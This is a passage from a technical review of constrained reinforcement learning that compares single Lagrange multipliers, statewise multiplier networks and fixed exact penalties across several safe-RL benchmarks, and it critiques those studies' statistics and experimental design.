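$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(\bar C + M(\lambda) - d\big),$$

where $M(\lambda)$ is a weighted average cost that counts episodes with a high penalised return $R-\lambda C$ more heavily. The constants $\tau$ and $\beta$ control how uneven the weights are and how strongly the multiplier responds. A simple search finds $\lambda$, so there is no multiplier learning rate to tune. Because the formula adds two averages, the penalty can switch on before the average cost reaches the limit.

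In the two-state example, the multiplier settles at about 0.5 with the default settings, $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The costs are then 3.5 in A and 19.5 in B, so B is still far over its limit, and the average of 11.5 is also too high. The weighting makes this worse because it gives B's higher-cost episodes almost no influence on $M(\lambda)$. Setting $\beta=1$ would make the average exactly 10 at the balance point, but the multiplier then alternates between 0 and 6 if the policy re-optimises fully each round.

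Yu and colleagues prove convergence for policies stored as tables, provided that neither the policy nor the multiplier changes too much in response to the other. The algorithm converges to the constrained optimum only for a particular $\beta$, which depends on the optimal multiplier. For other values of $\beta$, they bound the constraint violation.

On a simulated Ant robot with a cost limit of 25, the method still reduced the share of training updates above the limit from 38.7 per cent with PPO-Lag to 6.7 per cent, with almost the same final reward. It did this by changing the update rule, without giving each state its own multiplier. Part of the reduction comes from a more cautious policy, since the average cost at the end of training was 19.7 instead of 22.5.

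## Do the gains hold when the base algorithm is the same?

Measuring what a multiplier network adds requires training the same base algorithm with a single multiplier and with $\lambda(s)$. The original experiments, from 2021, compared an SAC-based method with on-policy baselines. A year later, *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of multiplier on the same base algorithm, TD3. Both versions used the same learning rates, a cost limit of 0.1 and five random seeds.

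### Two driving tasks

In SpeedLimit, a four-wheeled race car earns reward for driving forward, and each step above 1.5 m/s has a cost of 1. Episodes last 500 steps. MetaDrive is a driving simulator in which a car has to reach a series of markers, and each step on which it collides or leaves the road has a cost of 1. Zhang and colleagues doubled the simulator's usual traffic density. The last column gives the results of their own method, exact penalty optimisation, which uses a fixed penalty. Each range is a 95 per cent confidence interval.

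| | Single multiplier | Feasible actor-critic | Exact penalty optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit, reward | 566 ± 69 | 632 ± 35 | 685 ± 3 |
| SpeedLimit, cost per episode | 7.28 ± 3.11 | 7.83 ± 5.23 | 5.44 ± 0.53 |
| MetaDrive, success rate | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| MetaDrive, cost per episode | 9.23 ± 4.88 | 3.29 ± 0.50 | 4.29 ± 0.71 |

On SpeedLimit the multiplier network did not make the car any safer, and its lead in reward is within the noise. On MetaDrive it cut the cost by almost two thirds, but the car reached its destination slightly less often. The drop in cost is probably real, but the intervals make it look more certain than it is, because the paper calls them normal intervals, which are too narrow for five runs. With the usual correction for small samples, the difference of 5.9 has a margin of error of about 6.9. The single multiplier's interval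 is also ten times as wide as the network's, so one or two bad runs could account for much of the gap.

None of the three methods came close to meeting the limit on SpeedLimit. A limit of 0.1 allows about one dangerous step in a thousand, or one every two episodes, but all three averaged more than five per episode.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the multiplier's learning rate. Higher rates made the learning curves fluctuate more and could badly damage the final policy, so they recommend a rate far below the policy's learning rate. They report that feasible actor-critic was especially sensitive to this rate, but the evidence is weak. They tested the single multiplier on SpeedLimit and the multiplier network on MetaDrive, so the difference may come from the tasks. Greater sensitivity is still plausible, since each update to the network's weights changes the multipliers of many states.

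### A fixed penalty in place of the network

Exact penalty optimisation removes the contest between policy and multiplier altogether. It replaces $\lambda(s)$ with a constant $\kappa$ and applies it only to the part of the cost value above the limit:

$$L_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa\,\max\{0,\;Q_C(s,\pi(s))-d\}\Big].$$

In the example with starts A and B, the policy then minimises $\tfrac12(a-p)^2 + \kappa\max\{0,a-10\}$ in each state, where $p$ is the cost it would choose without the penalty. At A, $p=4$ is below the limit of 10, so the penalty has no effect. At B, $p=20$, so the chosen cost falls as $20-\kappa$ until $\kappa=10$ and stays at the limit for larger $\kappa$.

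| Fixed factor κ | Cost in A | Cost in B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 18 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | −6.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | −25 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | −25 |

When $\kappa$ is at least 10, the solution is the same as with separate multipliers. A single multiplier of 10 would have reduced A's cost to zero. The fixed penalty avoids this because the maximum sets it to zero in A. In B, with $\kappa=20$, raising the cost slightly above the limit would add 10 units of reward and 20 units of penalty per unit of cost, while lowering it would lose reward without reducing the penalty, so the policy stays at the limit.

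The general theorem says that the two problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the greatest optimal multiplier. (Strictly, it has to be larger. If the reward is $a$ and the limit is $a\le 0$, the optimal multiplier is 1, but with $\kappa=1$ every positive $a$ scores as well as zero.)

So a limit on each state requires comparing each state's cost value with the limit separately, which the cost critic already makes possible, but it does not require learning a multiplier for each state. A multiplier network has to find the right weight on cost for every state, whereas a fixed penalty only needs one weight that is large enough for all of them.

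$\kappa$ is hard to choose because nobody knows the greatest multiplier in advance. Zhang and colleagues used $\kappa=5$, which would leave B at a cost of 15. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also multiply the necessary $\kappa$ by ten. Where no finite multiplier is optimal, no finite $\kappa$ is exact. In the earlier example with a cost of $a^2$, a limit of zero and a preferred action of 4, $\kappa=5$ leaves the action at $4/11$, or about 0.36. The same applies to infeasible states, where the policy keeps accepting some danger in exchange for reward.

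A fixed penalty also depends more directly on the cost critic. If the critic briefly underestimates a dangerous state's cost and puts it below the limit, the penalty disappears there, whereas a multiplier that has grown over many updates would stay positive for a while. A fixed penalty also leaves no $\lambda(s)$ to inspect afterwards, so a designer can't see how much reward the policy gives up for safety in each state.

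In practice these drawbacks did little harm. On SpeedLimit the fixed penalty had the highest reward and the lowest cost of the three methods, and its runs varied much less. On MetaDrive its cost and success rate were both slightly higher than feasible actor-critic's. Zhang and colleagues found that a small penalty factor could leave the cost too high, but the learning curves were almost identical once the factor was large enough. They were testing their own method, so their results call for some caution, but they had less to tune than a multiplier network requires.

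### Six tasks and an uneven start

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (AAAI 2023), by the same group, extended the comparison. It again used TD3, five seeds and a limit of 0.1. SpeedLimit used a four-legged ant instead of a car. In the other tasks, a cart balanced a pole, a quadrotor followed a circle, a point robot avoided hazards, a robot arm pushed a cube past an obstacle, and a car drove in MetaDrive. Each cell gives the figure for the single multiplier first, then for feasible actor-critic.

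| Task | Return | Unsafe steps after training (%) | Unsafe steps during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 897; 979 | 27.17 ± 14.00; 1.07 ± 0.58 | 8.01; 1.85 |
| Stabilization | 232; 214 | 0.03 ± 0.06; 0.02 ± 0.03 | 9.05; 2.07 |
| PathTracking | 241; 218 | 5.77 ± 2.27; 6.33 ± 3.55 | 12.18; 11.92 |
| SafetyGym | 12.3; 9.7 | 2.47 ± 0.41; 1.84 ± 0.88 | 4.31; 3.97 |
| PandaPush | 0.77; 0.92 | 6.28 ± 4.44; 3.48 ± 2.55 | 10.37; 4.28 |
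| SafeDriving | 0.74; 0.69 | 1.85 ± 0.98; 0.66 ± 0.10 | 2.33; 1.30 |

Feasible actor-critic ended with fewer unsafe steps than the single-multiplier method on five of the six tasks, but the evidence that it is safer comes mainly from SpeedLimit. The two methods were equally safe on Stabilization, and the gap on SafetyGym is within the noise. The SafeDriving rates and their intervals equal the MetaDrive costs and intervals from *SafeRL-Kit* divided by 500, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. On PandaPush, the single-multiplier method has the same rate and interval as Safety Layer, another method in the table, which may be a copying error. Feasible actor-critic also had a lower return on four tasks.

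The 27 per cent rate on SpeedLimit is far too high to result from averaging over states. Training failed to enforce the single multiplier's constraint, which would have brought the rate down to about 0.1 per cent.

Statewise multipliers are meant to stop states below the limit from offsetting states above it, but a limit of 0.1 leaves hardly any room for such offsetting. In the two-state example, A was 6 below its limit and could offset a large excess in B. When the limit is 0.1 and costs cannot be negative, no state can be more than 0.1 below it. If the average cost value is 0.1, at most 1 per cent of the sampled states can have a cost value of 10 or more. With a limit of exactly zero, and every state feasible, the average and statewise constraints allow the same policies. These benchmarks therefore mostly test which multiplier trains better, and provide little evidence about whether a statewise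 limit is a better goal.

The two multipliers also started at different values. The appendix to the AAAI study lists a starting value of 0 for the single multiplier. A new network usually outputs values near zero, which softplus turns into multipliers of about 0.69, so feasible actor-critic probably began with a penalty in every state. With a learning rate of 0.00001, plain gradient steps and an average excess of 10, the single multiplier would need about 6,900 updates to reach 0.69.

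A head start would explain the Stabilization results well. Both policies ended up almost perfectly safe, but the one with the single multiplier took more than four times as many unsafe steps during training. The head start can't be the whole explanation, because on the car version of SpeedLimit the two methods had similar rates of unsafe steps over all of training, at 6 and 7 per cent. A run with the single multiplier starting at 0.69 would have shown how much the head start mattered.

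The AAAI study's own method, Unrolling Safety Layer, trains the policy with the fixed penalty and then corrects each action before the agent takes it. The correction shifts the action in up to 20 small steps towards a lower estimated cost, which makes choosing an action about five times slower. An ablation on two tasks shows how the fixed penalty does without the correction:

| Task | Fixed penalty alone: return; unsafe steps (%) | Feasible actor-critic: return; unsafe steps (%) |
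|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 1016; 5.05 ± 2.69 | 979; 1.07 ± 0.58 |
| PathTracking | 242; 0.49 ± 0.09 | 218; 6.33 ± 3.55 |

The network was safer on one task, and the fixed penalty was safer on the other. (The ablation's PathTracking rates seem to be half what they should be, since the unconstrained policy's rate is 24.2 per cent in the ablation and 48.4 per cent in the main comparison. Even doubled, the fixed penalty's rate is only about 1 per cent.) The better choice evidently depends on the task, and perhaps on whether 5 is a good factor for it.

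### A comparison on TRPO

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, compared a single multiplier with a multiplier network, using TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, as the base for both. It tested them on 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle, with a cost limit of zero. This is by far the broadest comparison, and the group had no stake in either method, but each result averages only two seeds.

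The network had a higher return than the single multiplier in 36 of the 45 combinations and a higher episode cost in 32. For example, when an ant had to reach targets among eight hazards, the network had a return of 48 and a cost of 5.7, compared with 35 and 2.8 for the single multiplier. The network did better on both measures in 10 combinations and worse on both in 6. In 26 it had a higher return and a higher cost, as one would expect if its penalty were simply weaker.

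In the TD3 experiments, by contrast, the multiplier network usually produced the more cautious policy. The reversal may be due to the settings, since Zhao and colleagues tuned each method by hand and ended with a learning rate of 0.005 for the single multiplier and 0.0001 for the network.

There is also a problem with the objective they print for the network. It multiplies $\lambda(s)$ by the excess of the policy's average cost, $C(\pi)-d$, instead of the excess in state $s$. The average cost is the same number whatever $s$ is, so it comes out of the expectation:

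$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,(C(\pi)-d)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\big]\,(C(\pi)-d).$$

Only the network's average output matters here, so the network acts as a single multiplier. If the code follows the formula, the benchmark did not test a statewise constraint. The formula may be a misprint, but either way the results are weak evidence against feasible actor-critic.

### Eight tasks on SAC

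The longest runs in the off-policy comparisons are from the 2026 paper that introduced SAC-ALaM, the method with a quadratic penalty and a multiplier network fitted to targets. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 4 million steps, with five seeds, on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Some tasks set a speed limit, and in others the agent reaches target locations, circles inside a boundary or presses buttons. The paper also compares it with two other versions of SAC. SAC-Lag has a single multiplier, and SAC-LagNet, the paper's name for feasible actor-critic, has a multiplier network trained by ordinary dual ascent. The cost limit was again 0.1.

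SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet both oscillated strongly during training. On the Button tasks, the hardest of the eight, SAC-Lag seriously violated the limit, while SAC-LagNet was overly cautious, which lowered its return. SAC-ALaM stayed safe and earned a high return on all eight tasks.

The researchers were again testing their own method, though one of them, Shengbo Eben Li, had also worked on the original feasible actor-critic, so they presumably knew how to run it. The paper lists one set of hyperparameters and doesn't report a search over learning rates for the baselines. *SafeRL-Kit* had found feasible actor-critic sensitive to the learning rate, so a poor choice of rate may explain part of its instability here.

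Almost all the results are learning curves, which makes the size of the differences hard to judge. One summary plot averages the last 10 per cent of training over all the tasks, after rescaling each task so that the lowest result becomes 0 and the highest 1. SAC-ALaM does best on both return and cost. But the plot can't show whether a method met the cost limit, because a cost of 2 on a task where the methods range from 1 to 3 gets the same score as a cost of 50 on a task where they range from 0 to 100.

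Three of the other baselines bear on whether a network is needed:

- SAC-PID uses the controller-like update of Stooke and colleagues. It oscillated less than SAC-Lag, often at the expense of return, and was too cautious on the Button tasks.
- ASAC adds a quadratic penalty to SAC, following an earlier method for PPO. It too was steadier, with lower returns. If it has a single multiplier, its comparison with SAC-ALaM is the nearest thing to a fair test of the network under an improved update. However, the paper's introduction suggests that the authors had tried this earlier method on multiplier networks, so ASAC may have one as well.
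- P3O uses a fixed penalty like the one in exact penalty optimisation, but on PPO. It violated the limit on the Button tasks. Because it is on-policy, this doesn't tell us how a fixed penalty on SAC would have done.

SAC-FPI treats some states differently from others without using multipliers. It follows the method of Yang, Zheng and colleagues in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which divides states by whether the current policy is safe when starting from them. The policy maximises reward in the safe states and minimises danger in the others. Yang and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods oscillate because they guarantee a safe policy only at the end of the optimisation, not during it. In the 2026 tests, SAC-FPI and SAC-LagNet were both too cautious on the Button tasks.

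### The regression step and the heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fitting the multiplier network to targets matters by replacing that step with gradient ascent and keeping the rest of SAC-ALaM. The altered version oscillated more, got less reward and was less safe. This supports their argument that gradient steps on shared weights distort the multipliers of neighbouring states. But the fitting takes five steps per round, and they don't say how many the altered version took. If it took only one, its multipliers were also learned more slowly, and the ablation doesn't separate that effect from the distortion.

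They did not run the opposite ablation, keeping the quadratic penalty but replacing the multiplier network with a single multiplier. The penalty grows with each state's excess, so even with a constant $\lambda$ the weight on cost would be higher in dangerous states than in safe ones. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the quadratic term, for the same reason that a fixed penalty works as well as it does.

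The heatmaps are the best evidence that the network learned something useful about individual states. On the Goal task, as described earlier, SAC-ALaM's multipliers responded to speed in a way that made physical sense, while SAC-LagNet's were high almost everywhere at high speed. On the Circle task, the agent drives anticlockwise round a circle without leaving a bounded area. SAC-ALaM's map was symmetrical when the agent was stationary, but when it was moving east, the high multipliers shifted to the right-hand side and were highest at the lower right, where its momentum and its turn both carry it towards the boundary. SAC-LagNet's map did not show this effect of velocity.

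The heatmaps show that SAC-ALaM has better multipliers than SAC-LagNet, but not that a designer learns more from those multipliers than from the cost critic, which all these methods already have. A map of the critic's estimates might show much the same pattern, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Costs per episode and violations per state

None of these four studies measured violations state by state. *SafeRL-Kit* and the 2026 paper report the cost of whole episodes, the AAAI study reports the share of unsafe steps, and *GUARD* reports both. Only the 2021 histograms show cost values for individual states, and those values appear to be critic estimates.

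The missing measurement could change this comparison considerably. Suppose two policies each take 8 unsafe steps in a row in every 500-step episode, which is roughly the cost both kinds of multiplier had on SpeedLimit. The first policy takes them at the start of the episode, so only those 8 states have a cost value above the limit of 0.1. The second takes them at the end, and its cost value is already above the limit more than 430 steps earlier, so about 440 of the 500 states exceed it. Both policies have the same cost per episode, but the second breaks the statewise constraint in about 55 times as many states.
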